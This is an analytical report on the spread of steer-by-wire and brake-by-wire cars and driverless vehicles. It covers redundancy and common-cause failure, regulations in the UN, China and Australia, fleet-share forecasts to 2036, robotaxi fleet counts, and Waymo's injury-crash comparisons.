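Suppose p is one in 10,000. If the channels are fully independent, β is zero and both fail on one trip in 100 million. If only 1% of failures have a shared cause, both fail on about one trip in a million, a hundred times as often. Even a small fraction of shared causes can account for most double failures, so engineers try to give each channel its own wiring, battery and chips.

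A bad software update is the extreme case. If both channels run the same faulty program, β is 1 and the second channel adds no protection. Nor does it protect against a false command from upstream. If a lane-keeping program wrongly sends both controllers a command to turn left, both motors turn left, and comparing the channels reveals no fault because their outputs match. Li Auto's test of disconnecting signals covers missing commands and provides little evidence about wrong ones.

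Engineers can defend against some wrong commands by writing the software for the two channels separately, or by adding a monitor that blocks absurd ones, such as turning the wheels to full lock at 120 km/h. Commands that would be normal at another moment are harder for a monitor to catch. Each lane change in the Chinese steering test moves the car at least 3 metres sideways, and on a two-lane road the same move at the wrong time would put the car in front of oncoming traffic.

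Li Auto's design shows why full drive-by-wire could give steering and braking more shared causes of failure. Liu says that other carmakers buy these systems from different suppliers, each with its own closed software, so they cannot be controlled as one. Li Auto wrote its own software for steering, braking and suspension and placed it in a single architecture. The driving assistance can now convert its planned path directly into forces at the wheels, and Liu says the delay has fallen from over 100 milliseconds to under 30. That should help in an emergency, since a car at 100 km/h travels about two metres in the 70 milliseconds saved. However, one mistake in the shared code could affect both the steering and the brakes.

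Liu says vehicle control and driving assistance run in physically separate areas of the chip. This separation should keep a crash in one program from stopping the other, but it can't filter out every bad path the driving assistance sends, because the chassis software is designed partly to carry out those paths.

### The by-wire cars on sale

The first series-production car with steer-by-wire was the 2013 Infiniti Q50. It had a clutch that could mechanically reconnect the steering column if the electronics failed. Within months, Infiniti recalled some of the cars because freezing temperatures could disable the steer-by-wire system, according to Automotive IQ. Such a clutch brings back the weight, cost and bulk that carmakers hoped to save, and steer-by-wire remained largely experimental for most of the following decade.

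Newer steer-by-wire systems rely on electronic redundancy. Tesla uses one in the Cybertruck, and Lexus offers one in the RZ. ChinaEVHome's *China Issues Steer-by-Wire Standard with NIO Leading Implementation* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators cleared the NIO ET9 for sale in November 2024, with deliveries due from March 2025. The trade site GlobalChinaEV says the ET9 has no mechanical redundancy. Mercedes-Benz confirmed steer-by-wire for its revised EQS in 2026, the first from a German carmaker.

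All these cars replaced the steering link, but none combined that change with fluid-free brakes until 2026. When Nexteer announced series production on 28 April, it said its steering was helping to bring to market the first production passenger car with a full drive-by-wire chassis. Nexteer identified the carmaker only as a leading Chinese maker of new energy vehicles. The car is probably Li Auto's L9 Livis, because Li Auto describes it in almost the same words and Nexteer lists Li Auto among its customers.

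*Li Auto's L9 Livis Core Component Supplier Overview* (Ma and Ren, 2026) confirms that electromechanical brakes, steer-by-wire and rear-wheel steering are standard on the Livis. *Li Auto L9 Livis Edition Launches with 5nm AI Chip* (Internet Info Agency, 2026) reports that deliveries of the new L9 began on 17 May, but that only the more expensive of its two versions has the by-wire chassis.

There are still few of these cars. The Livis costs 559,800 yuan (about $80,600). Li Auto sold 2,732 of the previous L9 in December 2025, a rough indication of the market for such a car. Beecham (2025), in *2026 Automotive Analyst Outlook*, a collection of S&P Global Mobility forecasts, names cost as the main obstacle and expects wider adoption of by-wire steering and brakes from 2028 or 2029.

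Some carmakers considered using hydraulic brakes at the front wheels and brakes driven by electric motors at the rear. If the motors failed, the front brakes would still stop the car. Liu told Cheng that Li Auto rejected this design because it carried the development cost of electromechanical brakes with less than half the benefit, and because the software couldn't control all four wheels alike. He also said that fully electric brakes stop the car over two metres sooner than electrohydraulic ones. These are a manufacturer's claims about its own product, but they explain why mechanical fallback may disappear even where regulators would let carmakers keep it.

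### What the rules permit

UN rules have allowed steering without a mechanical link since the 2005 text. Earlier rules assumed that a strong enough mechanical link wouldn't fail, so the drafters had to set requirements for electronic systems. If the part that carries the signals fails, the car must still steer as well as an intact one. A car with a serious steering fault must also be unable to keep driving indefinitely above 10 km/h. UNECE's *UN R79* (2025) records that the countries that apply the rule voted 35 to 0 in June 2025 to clarify its provisions for steer-by-wire.

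Brakes took longer. UNECE's *UN R13-H* (2024) covers an amendment, since adopted, for car brakes that use stored electrical energy to carry the driver's command and press the pads. According to a Council of the EU paper, the amendment lets normal braking rely purely on stored electricity, as long as the driver controls the braking. Beecham's colleagues at S&P expect the first such brakes in Europe in 2028 or 2029.

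China has moved faster from rules to cars. Its new braking standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB 21670-2025* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. After a failure in an electric braking system, the driver must be able to press the pedal fully eight times and still get the required emergency braking on the ninth. Liu says the system must raise an alarm if braking falls below 65% of full deceleration, and that braking may never fall below 25%. At 25%, a car needs four times its normal braking distance, so a driver following too closely could still hit the car in front.

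The Chinese steering standard followed on 1 July 2026. Carmakers may still fit a mechanical backup, but they no longer have to, according to All About Industries. Australia's steering rule has a similar effect (Australian Government, 2018). It requires that the failure of any non-mechanical part not prevent effective steering, so a by-wire system with a working spare can comply.

Most of these requirements deal with parts that break. The 2005 UN text assumes no more than one steering failure at a time, and the Chinese braking standard assumes the same for emergency braking. That is reasonable for worn-out sensors and broken wires, but a faulty update can affect both channels at once. The Chinese standard does require that the brakes not act against the driver's intent when the electronic control fails, but this is harder to ensure if the failure is a command that looks valid.

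The 2005 UN steering text does not allow general approval of steering that follows signals from outside the car, such as those from roadside beacons, and the Chinese standard does not cover such systems. Neither prevents someone from changing the software on board, which separate cybersecurity rules address.

The newest international guidance has a similar gap. ISO 19725, published in May 2026, gives safety guidelines for steer-by-wire in cars and light vans (ISO, 2026). It describes its requirements as "necessary but not sufficient". It covers manual driving with the driver's hands on the steering wheel and has no requirements for automated steering, although Nexteer promotes its steering system partly as an interface for autonomous driving.

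## How long by-wire cars take to fill the fleet

The rules now allow cars without a steering column, but steer-by-wire was standard on fewer than 1% of new passenger cars in China in the first nine months of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Smart Chassis Can No Longer Wait for Every Technology to Mature* (2026). Between April and September, carmakers there installed 15,160 sets of electromechanical brakes, more than 99% of them in one model, the Li Auto L9 Livis.

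By-wire cars will probably make up a much larger share of sales by 2036, but their share of the cars on the road will lag well behind.

### From sales to stock

The world has roughly 1.6 billion cars, vans, trucks and buses in use, and sales of new ones came to about 99 million in 2025, or about 6% of the fleet. The fleet figure is less certain than the sales figure because some countries' registers still list vehicles scrapped long ago. The average age of the world's vehicles is even harder to establish. The average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, and that average has risen by about 10% in ten years.

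The rule that adds sales to the stock and subtracts scrappage also works for by-wire vehicles alone. Few of them will be old enough to scrap before 2036, so we can leave scrappage out for now. If the size of the fleet also stays the same, by-wire's share of it after ten years is

6% × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀)

where s₁ is by-wire's share of sales in the first year, s₂ its share in the second, and so on. These examples count every vehicle with steer-by-wire, whatever brakes it has.

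Suppose the by-wire share of new vehicles rises evenly from 1% in 2027 to 25% in 2036. The ten yearly shares average 13%, so they add up to 130%. If each year's new vehicles make up 6% of the fleet, about 7.8% of vehicles on the road would be by-wire at the end of 2036, or some 125 million.

The fleet share also depends on how early by-wire's share of sales grows. If that share starts at 1% and grows by 43% a year, it again reaches 25% in 2036, but the fleet share is only 4.8% because most of the growth comes late.

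| By-wire's share of sales, 2027 to 2036 | Yearly sales as a share of the fleet | By-wire's share of the fleet at the end |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 25%, growing 43% a year | 6% | 4.8% |
| From 1% to 25%, rising evenly | 6% | 7.8% |
| From 1% to 50%, rising evenly | 6% | 15.3% |
| China alone, from 1% to 50%, rising evenly | 8% (assumed) | 20.4% |
| Every new vehicle from 2027 | 6% | 60% |

The 8% for China is an assumption based on its large car market and fairly young fleet. It excludes cars that China exports, since they join other countries' fleets. The last row is an upper limit. Even if every carmaker dropped the steering column next year, about two in five vehicles would still have one in 2036.

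A growing fleet lowers these figures slightly, because the by-wire vehicles sold early become a smaller share of the total. If the fleet grows 2% a year, the 7.8% becomes 7.4%.

### What happened with earlier features

The best record of how features spread comes from the Highway Loss Data Institute, an American non-profit that studies insurance data and has followed safety features through the US fleet for decades. Automotive Fleet's *Study Says Automotive Safety Technologies Take Average of 30 Years Before Available* (2012) gives the institute's early results, and the institute's own *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) gives later ones.

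| Feature | Years to 25% of registered vehicles | Years to 50% | Years to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side airbags | 10 | 15 | 31 (forecast in 2012) |
| Stability control, introduced in 1995 | 16 | About 20 | 39 (forecast) |
| Automatic front braking, introduced in 2006 | About 17 | About 22 (forecast) | 39 (forecast) |

The rows for airbags and stability control include all vehicles on which the feature was available, as standard or as an option. The row for automatic braking includes only vehicles estimated to have it. In 2023, automatic braking was available on 36% of registered vehicles but fitted to an estimated 28%. The fleet lagged far behind new model lines, 78% of which had it as standard that year.

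Data on stability control can be used to check the stock rule. It was available on 47% of registered vehicles in 2014 and 80% in 2023, a rise of 3.7 percentage points a year. The law required it on new cars throughout, so a formula that ignores scrappage would predict a rise of about 6 points a year. Most of the difference is probably due to the scrapping of cars that already had stability control. If they made up a third of scrapped cars, the yearly rise would be about 4 points, close to the actual figure. Few by-wire vehicles will be old enough to scrap by 2036, so this correction will not matter much for them.

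Steer-by-wire has had a much slower start than any feature in the table. Stability control was available on 20.5% of all registered American vehicles thirteen years after its introduction, while steer-by-wire hasn't reached 1% of new cars in China thirteen years after the first car to use it. It may be fairer to count from about 2026, when the first cars built to China's new rules arrived. If by-wire then spread as fast as side airbags did, it would reach a quarter of the fleet in 2036. But because yearly sales equal 6% of the fleet, by-wire cars would have to average 42% of sales over the decade.

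### How the institute makes its forecasts

For every model, the institute records whether a feature was standard, optional or unavailable, and matches this to registration data. For optional features, it uses vehicle identification numbers from 13 manufacturers to estimate how many buyers chose them. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the past shares of vehicles with the feature, using only the calendar year and the model year as inputs, and extends the curve to 2050. The 2024 forecasts assume that new registrations grow by 0.7% a year and that each model year leaves the road slightly more slowly than the one before.

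These forecasts have been good at medium range but somewhat too optimistic about when a feature will reach nearly the whole fleet. In 2012, the institute expected stability control to reach half the fleet about 20 years after its introduction, and it had reached 47% after 19. But the predicted date for reaching 95% moved from 2029 in the 2012 study to 2032 in the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2015) and 2034 in the 2024 edition.

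The method also assumes that every feature eventually approaches 100%, which isn't guaranteed. Headlights that swivel into bends were standard on 15% of new model lines in 2015, became less common until 2020, and only returned to 15% by 2023. The institute suggests that good fixed LED headlights may have slowed their spread. Steer-by-wire could also stall if ordinary electric steering is good enough for most buyers.

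A legal requirement speeds up the spread of a feature only modestly, because it applies to new cars and leaves older ones on the road. In 2015, the institute calculated that requiring features on all 2016 models would bring them to 95% of vehicles at most six years sooner. For front crash prevention, which warns the driver or brakes, the date would move from 2045 to 2039. The United States has required rear cameras on new cars since May 2018, but the institute doesn't expect them on 95% of vehicles until 2040. The Chinese and European rules permit steer-by-wire but don't require it, so it won't get even this small speedup.

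The institute's record also helps to estimate c, the share of dangerous machines in which software can control motion. Stability control already lets software apply the brakes on most American cars, and by 2036 it will do so on nearly all of them. In its 2025 update, as summarised by the National Safety Council, the institute predicts that by 2029, 55% of cars will have automatic front braking but only 24% will have adaptive cruise control with lane centring, which steers continuously. The 24% figure understates the share of cars that software could steer, because many cars without lane centring have an electric steering motor.

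### Forecasts of by-wire sales

Patricio Barbale of S&P Global Mobility gives the most useful published forecast, in the collection edited by Beecham. He thinks steer-by-wire and brake-by-wire will begin to spread in 2028 or 2029 and could reach about 30% of the global market by around 2037. He doesn't say how many cars would have both.

If we read the 30% as steer-by-wire's share of new vehicles, we can use the stock rule to estimate its share of the fleet. If its share of sales stays at 1% through 2028 and then rises evenly to 30% in 2037, by-wire vehicles would make up 7.6% of the fleet at the end of 2036, almost the same as in the even rise to 25%.

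Most other public forecasts estimate revenue, and their estimates differ widely. Three of them are Global Info Research's *Global Vehicle Steer-by-wire System Market 2024 by Manufacturers, Regions, Type and Application*, Market Glass' *Automotive Steer-by-Wire Systems* and Global Market Insights' *Automotive Steer-by-Wire System Market Size & Share 2026-2035* (2026).

| Publisher | Starting revenue | Forecast revenue | Growth per year |
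|---|---|---|---|
| Global Info Research | $94 million (2023) | $7.2 billion (2030) | 86% |
| Market Glass | $3.1 billion (2023) | $4.8 billion (2030) | 6.4% |
| Global Market Insights | $1.1 billion (2025) | $12.8 billion (2035) | 25.2% (from 2026) |

The first two estimates differ by a factor of 33 for 2023, a year that had ended or nearly ended when they were made, but by a factor of only 1.5 for 2030. The large gap between their growth rates therefore comes mostly from their different starting figures.

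At a plausible price of $1,000 per system, $94 million would buy systems for 94,000 cars, and $3.1 billion would buy them for 3.1 million. Only a handful of models had steer-by-wire in 2023, so 3.1 million cars is not credible and $94 million is the more believable starting point. Market Glass probably counts parts that ordinary power steering also uses, since one of its categories is angle sensors.

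Definitions explain some of the other differences. Global Info Research counts only systems with no mechanical connection, while Technavio has a separate category for steer-by-wire with a mechanical backup. Global Market Insights includes parts sold for cars already on the road.

Even if a revenue forecast is correct, we can't work out how many cars will have by-wire steering without knowing the price per system. The $12.8 billion forecast for 2035 would equip about 13% of the vehicles now sold in a year at $1,000 per system, or about 26% at $500.

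Forecasts for brakes need even more care. *线控制动/转向* (李, 陈 and 秦, 2025), a Chinese brokerage report, counts electrohydraulic systems, which still use brake fluid, as brake-by-wire alongside electromechanical ones. Electrohydraulic brakes are already common in China. Under that definition, a forecast that most new Chinese cars will have "brake-by-wire" by 2030 could be right even if almost all of them still used brake fluid.

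### Why uptake could be slow or fast

The main obstacle is cost. Gasgoo reports that Xu Xinfu, an engineer at Nexteer, told a conference that steer-by-wire costs 1,000 to 2,000 yuan (about $145 to $290) more than conventional steering that already has redundancy. He asked what buyers would get for the extra money. Someone buying a 150,000-yuan car may not notice much difference.

Some drivers will dislike how by-wire steering feels. In an ordinary car, the steering wheel can go light when the front tyres lose grip on ice, and a by-wire car has to imitate that. Frost & Sullivan's *Steer-by-Wire Market, Global, 2024–2031* (2025) lists poor steering feel among the reasons for slow adoption, along with the need for redundant parts, complicated regulation and doubts about reliability. The consultancy expects growth to stay slow in the near term but thinks steer-by-wire will eventually become standard.

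Suppliers are more confident. One argues in S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Supplier Soundbytes* that the industry has largely dealt with the safety concerns, and that the harder task now is making steering work together with the brakes, motors and suspension. Suppliers have an interest in saying so, but the point about integration fits what Li Auto and NIO have done. That point also suggests that by-wire will spread mostly through newly designed cars, since fitting it to an old design means reworking several systems at once.

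Electric and plug-in hybrid cars made up 47.9% of new-car sales in China in 2025, according to 中投产业研究院's *2026 年智能网联汽车行业深度分析报告* (2026). Their makers compete by moving expensive features into cheaper models. Rear-wheel steering, once a luxury, is now available on a car that starts at 219,900 yuan. Chinese carmakers fitted it to 106,000 cars in the first ten months of 2025, 36.5% more than a year earlier, according to ResearchInChina's *Passenger Car Intelligent Steering Industry Research Report, 2025-2026* (2026).

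Electromechanical brakes have reached cheaper cars even faster. In November 2026, GAC Aion offered them on a 153,800-yuan version of its Ray7, less than a third of the price of the Livis. 李 and colleagues think by-wire steering and brakes could reach cheap cars sooner than the market expects. The Ray7 is some evidence for their view, though they were writing for investors, and one inexpensive model doesn't prove that buyers will choose it.

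Driverless vehicles could also speed up adoption. A car with nobody ready to take over must be able to keep steering after a part fails, so its maker has to pay for redundancy whether or not the car has a steering column. Steer-by-wire then adds only the smaller extra cost that Xu described, and it lets the designer fold the steering wheel away or leave it out. Robotaxis are too few to change the world's fleet much on their own, but private cars that share their technology could.

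Probably 5% to 8% of the world's vehicles will have steer-by-wire at the end of 2036. The share could reach about 15% if the technology becomes as common in cheap Chinese cars as the brokers hope, and China's share could then be around 20%. The share with no mechanical or hydraulic fallback for either steering or brakes will be lower, because some of these vehicles will still use brake fluid.

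## Driverless taxis, trucks and private cars

A by-wire car still has someone in the driver's seat, so it counts only towards the wide value of o. The narrow value counts only vehicles that need nobody at the wheel. Operators now have roughly 12,000 of these for use on public roads, about one in 130,000 of the world's vehicles, and nearly all are robotaxis.

### How Waymo's fleet has grown

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest fleet. It seldom publishes the fleet's size, but it files a recall with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, when it finds a safety defect, even one that needs only a software update. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo counts the vehicles to recall based on their software and whether they can drive without a person. If the whole fleet runs the defective software, the recall shows the fleet's size.

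| Date | Waymo vehicles | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,500 | Company announcement |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Recall of fifth-generation vehicles |
| April 2026 | 3,791 | Recall of fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Recall of fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles |

These figures come from CBT News' *Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026*, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) and Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo's fleet doubled in about half a year, then grew by 46% over the following year, or about 120 cars a month.

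*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. To grow from 4,488 to 20,000 by then, the company would have to add about 1,150 cars a month, nearly ten times the past year's rate. The 2026 goal already looks out of reach, since Waymo would have to add about 3,500 cars in the last six weeks of the year.

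### Registered, operating and planned

Tesla shows how far apart these three numbers can be. In June, Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* found 69 Tesla robotaxis on a new Texas state register, up from 42 two weeks earlier. By 17 November there were 1,507, compared with Waymo's 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). About half of the Teslas were Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals, and the rest were Model Ys. Tesla then registered 285 more Cybercabs in one day. If the number of Model Ys hasn't changed, the total is now about 1,840.

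Far fewer vehicles may be carrying passengers than the register lists. The register lists vehicles that a company may run without a driver, but Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) points out that it doesn't show how many trips they make or whether a safety employee is on board. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that riders had logged only 518 of the Cybercabs. *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) found that only eight Tesla robotaxis were active in Austin during one week in September. Riders' logs miss some cars, so the number in service is probably between the logged and registered totals.

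Tesla's plans are even larger. Teslarati reports that the company is expanding its Berlin factory to build up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029. But planned capacity is weak evidence of how many will be on the road. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, once expected to build 250,000 Cybertrucks a year, and Tesla is now winding down production of that model.

Chinese robotaxi companies are bigger than Western coverage suggests. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). It is still negotiating agreements for more than 4,000 vehicles abroad. WeRide said in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 robotaxis.

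We can estimate the size of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxi fleet in China from the distance it drives. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that the cars drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. Waymo was recently adding about 80 million kilometres a quarter with some 3,800 cars, or 21,000 kilometres per car. At that rate, Apollo Go would need about 1,600 cars. It would need more if its cars spend longer in slow city traffic than Waymo's, and a safety employee may have been on board for some of the distance.

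| Operator | Vehicles | What the number measures | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,488 (November 2026) | Vehicles able to drive without a person | 20,000 by the end of 2027 |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 (September 2026) | Company's own count | 3,500 by the end of 2026 |
| Tesla | About 1,840 (late November 2026) | Registered in Texas | Factory for up to 1 million a year from 2029 |
| Apollo Go | About 1,600 (third quarter of 2026) | Estimate from distance driven | No fleet target found |
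| WeRide | Over 1,000 (January 2026) | Company's own count | No fleet target found |
| Zoox (owned by Amazon) | 332 (December 2025) | Vehicles in a recall | No fleet target found |

These add up to about 12,000. The last two figures are old and probably too low, while the Tesla figure is higher than the number in service.

### Trucks and privately owned cars

Driverless trucks on public roads are much rarer, probably a few hundred worldwide at most. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the seat at the truck maker's request. Axios reports that the research firm Autnmy AI ranks Kodiak AI first among autonomous truck operators. Kodiak started its driverless work in an oilfield, largely on private roads.

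Pony.ai now earns slightly more from its trucks than from its robotaxis, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026). The truck revenue comes mostly from freight services and doesn't show how many trucks run with no one on board. The company has begun mass production of its latest heavy trucks and is deploying them in Jiangmen and at Mawan in Shenzhen. It is also starting to supply driverless light trucks to delivery companies in large Chinese cities.

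Level 3 private cars have existed since 2021, when Honda leased 100 in Japan. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 with a system for slow motorway traffic, offered on expensive models. Level 3 cars don't count towards the narrow value of o, because they need someone ready to take over.

Level 4 is only now reaching private owners. In November, Tesla began inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus a compulsory subscription of $299 a month. It aims to make the first deliveries in December, in the Texas cities where its robotaxis already operate. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, so an owner could not steer if the car made a mistake. Privately owned Cybercabs therefore belong with the robotaxis in this count.

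### The much larger number of supervised cars

Many more cars operate at level 2, steering and controlling their own speed while a driver watches. The Highway Loss Data Institute expects nearly a quarter of American cars to have lane centring with adaptive cruise control by 2029. Counting them with the robotaxis would greatly increase the total but hide the difference that o is meant to measure. Level 2 systems rely on the driver to brake when the software misses a red light, whereas a robotaxi's software has to detect its own mistake or stop safely when a sensor fails.

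A software update could move some of these cars to level 4. Tesla is the company most likely to try this, because it already uses an ordinary production car, the Model Y, as a robotaxi. Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report, says individual buyers still couldn't get the driverless system in October. To offer it to them, Tesla would need software that is safe without supervision on the roads its customers use, and cars with enough computing power and adequate backups for steering and braking. It would also need legal permission, a way to help stranded cars, and settled rules on who pays after a crash.

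If those conditions were met, the number of operator-free cars could jump overnight. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that Musk's pay package includes a target of 10 million active subscriptions to Tesla's supervised driving software. Moving that many cars to level 4 would multiply today's operator-free fleet by more than 800. The limits on building new vehicles would not apply, so this is the main way a forecast based on robotaxi production could be far too low.

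Regulators can also reverse the change. In November, California barred Waymo from freeways after the company's cars repeatedly entered construction zones, and Waymo then stopped offering freeway trips nationwide. A regulator could similarly require an owner to supervise a car that had been driving itself a week earlier.

### What limits growth

Waymo has depended on other companies to build its cars. It fitted its fifth-generation self-driving system to the Jaguar I-Pace, but CBT News reported in 2025 that Waymo was receiving its final shipment of those cars. Its growth now depends on the Ojai, a van from Geely's Chinese brand Zeekr, and on Hyundai, which says it will make "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo. If Hyundai does so, vehicle supply should no longer be the main limit on Waymo's growth.

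Trade policy makes China a less dependable source of vehicles for Waymo. The United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100% in 2024, enough to double the price of an imported vehicle before Waymo adds its sensors and computers. Other American rules restrict Chinese software in connected cars, which makes it hard for Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide to enter the country. The three companies have expanded in Europe, Asia and the Middle East instead.

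The Californian data suggest that a large fleet could manage with few remote staff, although they are often cited as a limit. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops in the third quarter at which a remote employee helped a Waymo, or 4.9 for every 1,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet of 20,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need help about 14,700 times a day. If each case took two minutes, that would be 490 hours of work a day, or about 20 people on duty at all times. Waymo would need several times as many to cover busy hours, and additional staff for cleaning, charging and repairs.

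The number of requests for remote help per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. The workload of remote staff therefore grows in proportion to the miles driven unless the software improves. A storm or power cut could also leave hundreds of cars needing help at once.

Permits are harder to plan for. *Here at Last* (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues, 2026), from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), estimates that approval for driverless service in a new city can take about two years. Texas is more permissive, which is partly why so many companies start there. NHTSA is also asking whether the Cybercab, which has no pedals or mirrors, meets federal safety standards. A company can lose permission it already has after a serious accident, and BCG thinks a single such accident could delay expansion for years.

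Cost and demand also affect how far robotaxis spread. BCG estimates that starting service in a new American city costs $15 million to $30 million, and that an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles to break even. In some markets, running a robotaxi still costs more than $8 per kilometre, far more than most passengers would pay. As Waymo added cars in California, its fleet there drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and 47.9% of its miles had no passenger. Summer disruption explains some of this, since freeway service had only partly resumed.

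### Forecasts for 2030 and 2035

BCG's base case for 2035 is about 350,000 robotaxis in the United States, 850,000 in China and 120,000 in Europe, or 1.32 million in all. Its full range worldwide is 700,000 to 3 million. We can compare these totals with today's fleet by calculating how fast it would have to grow to reach them in the nine years from the end of 2026.

| BCG forecast for 2035 | Robotaxis worldwide | Growth needed per year |
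|---|---|---|
| Low | 700,000 | 57% |
| Base case | 1.32 million | 69% |
| High | 3 million | 85% |

The American base case requires growth of about 55% a year, somewhat faster than Waymo grew in the past year. At that steady rate, the country would have about 39,000 robotaxis in 2030, close to the roughly 35,000 that Goldman Sachs forecast in 2025. If BCG's world total also grew at a steady rate, it would be just under 100,000 in 2030.

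BCG assumes that robotaxis will stay in large, rich cities for at least a decade and will compete mostly with taxis and ride-hailing, eventually taking 55% to 85% of those trips. It expects private cars to remain the usual choice for family errands and other multi-purpose trips. It expects the cost per kilometre of robotaxis to fall to about 80 cents in the United States, and the cost of entering a new city to halve.

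The forecast of 350,000 cars can be met only if expansion speeds up a good deal. BCG says operators currently add only 250 to 300 cars a year in each city. At that pace, one operator in one city would have roughly 2,500 cars after nine years, and reaching 350,000 would take 140 such operations, all starting now. For comparison, Waymo serves 15 American cities. Cheaper vehicles and easier mapping could allow much faster growth in the next few years, but that prediction can't be inferred from the present rate.

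Even 3 million robotaxis, the high forecast, would be only about 0.2% of the world's vehicles. But BCG leaves out private driverless cars, which could outnumber robotaxis if Tesla's update worked or its Berlin factory ran at full capacity.

### What earlier forecasts got wrong

In 2014, the research firm IHS Automotive forecast 54 million self-driving cars in use by 2035, with annual sales rising from about 230,000 in 2025 to 11.8 million in 2035. At the end of 2025, the entire driverless fleet still numbered in the thousands. It would have to grow by about 155% a year to get from today's 12,000 to 54 million by 2035. IHS included private cars that people could also drive, so its figure isn't directly comparable with BCG's, but its forecast for 2025 was far too high.

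Companies' own forecasts were no more accurate. Waymo announced in 2018 that it would take up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production. Eight years later, CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* put Waymo's fifth-generation fleet at nearly 3,900. In 2019, Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla started its robotaxi service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each carrying a safety employee.

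Most of these forecasts failed because nobody knew how long it would take to make software safe enough to drive alone. In 2020, only one city, Phoenix, had a robotaxi service open to the public. Forecasters could see the software improving but had no good way to tell how many rare situations it still had to learn to handle. Driverless cars now carry paying passengers every day, which shows that the technology can work, at least in cities where companies have mapped the streets and tested the cars.

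Expansion from thousands of cars to hundreds of thousands depends on factories, permits and costs, which are easier to observe than progress towards a first working system. Waymo's May 2025 plan to reach 3,500 vehicles in 2026 was about right, probably because the company already had the cars and a factory to convert them. The errors in older forecasts therefore don't justify dividing BCG's forecast by a fixed number.

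But the missed targets are a reason to distrust any that require deployment to speed up suddenly. Waymo also aimed for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*, and in October it was giving a little over half that many. Private level 4 cars would have to work on far more roads than robotaxis do, without a depot nearby, and there is still no record of them doing so.

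### Do driverless cars injure fewer people?

The largest comparison comes from Waymo itself and covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent. The data come from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

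Waymo counts its own crashes and compares them with police data on human drivers, adjusted to match the areas where its cars drive. Its cars had about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at human rates over the same distance. The difference is especially large at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. These differences are too large to be due to chance, so any serious objection has to be about how the comparison was made.

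Waymo has to report even minor contact, but human drivers often don't report crashes to the police, so Waymo's researchers raise the human crash rate to allow for missing reports. If that correction made up a third of the human injury-crash rate, removing it would leave about 2.5 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 73% lower.

The comparison may also favour Waymo because nearly half of its recent Californian miles had no passenger, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt. As a harsh test, we can count all of Waymo's injury crashes but only 52% of its miles. Its rate then rises to 1.3 per million miles, still about a third of the human rate. Empty seats also can't explain why crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent and those that injured cyclists 86% less frequent.

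Average human crash rates include drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo tested the effect of car age using insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven cars, slightly less than the 92% reduction against cars of all ages. Waymo staff worked on that study too, so an independent analysis with full access to the data would still be valuable.

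The evidence on deaths is weaker. American drivers have roughly 1.2 crash deaths per 100 million miles, or about three over the distance Waymo has driven, so one bad crash could change the comparison completely. Most of Waymo's miles were also on city streets in places with little snow, so they don't show how the cars would do on icy country roads.

Other companies have much less evidence than Waymo. In July, Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have 1.4 injury crashes on average over that distance, and about a one in four chance of having none. Tesla now claims more than 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes that these may include supervised driving.

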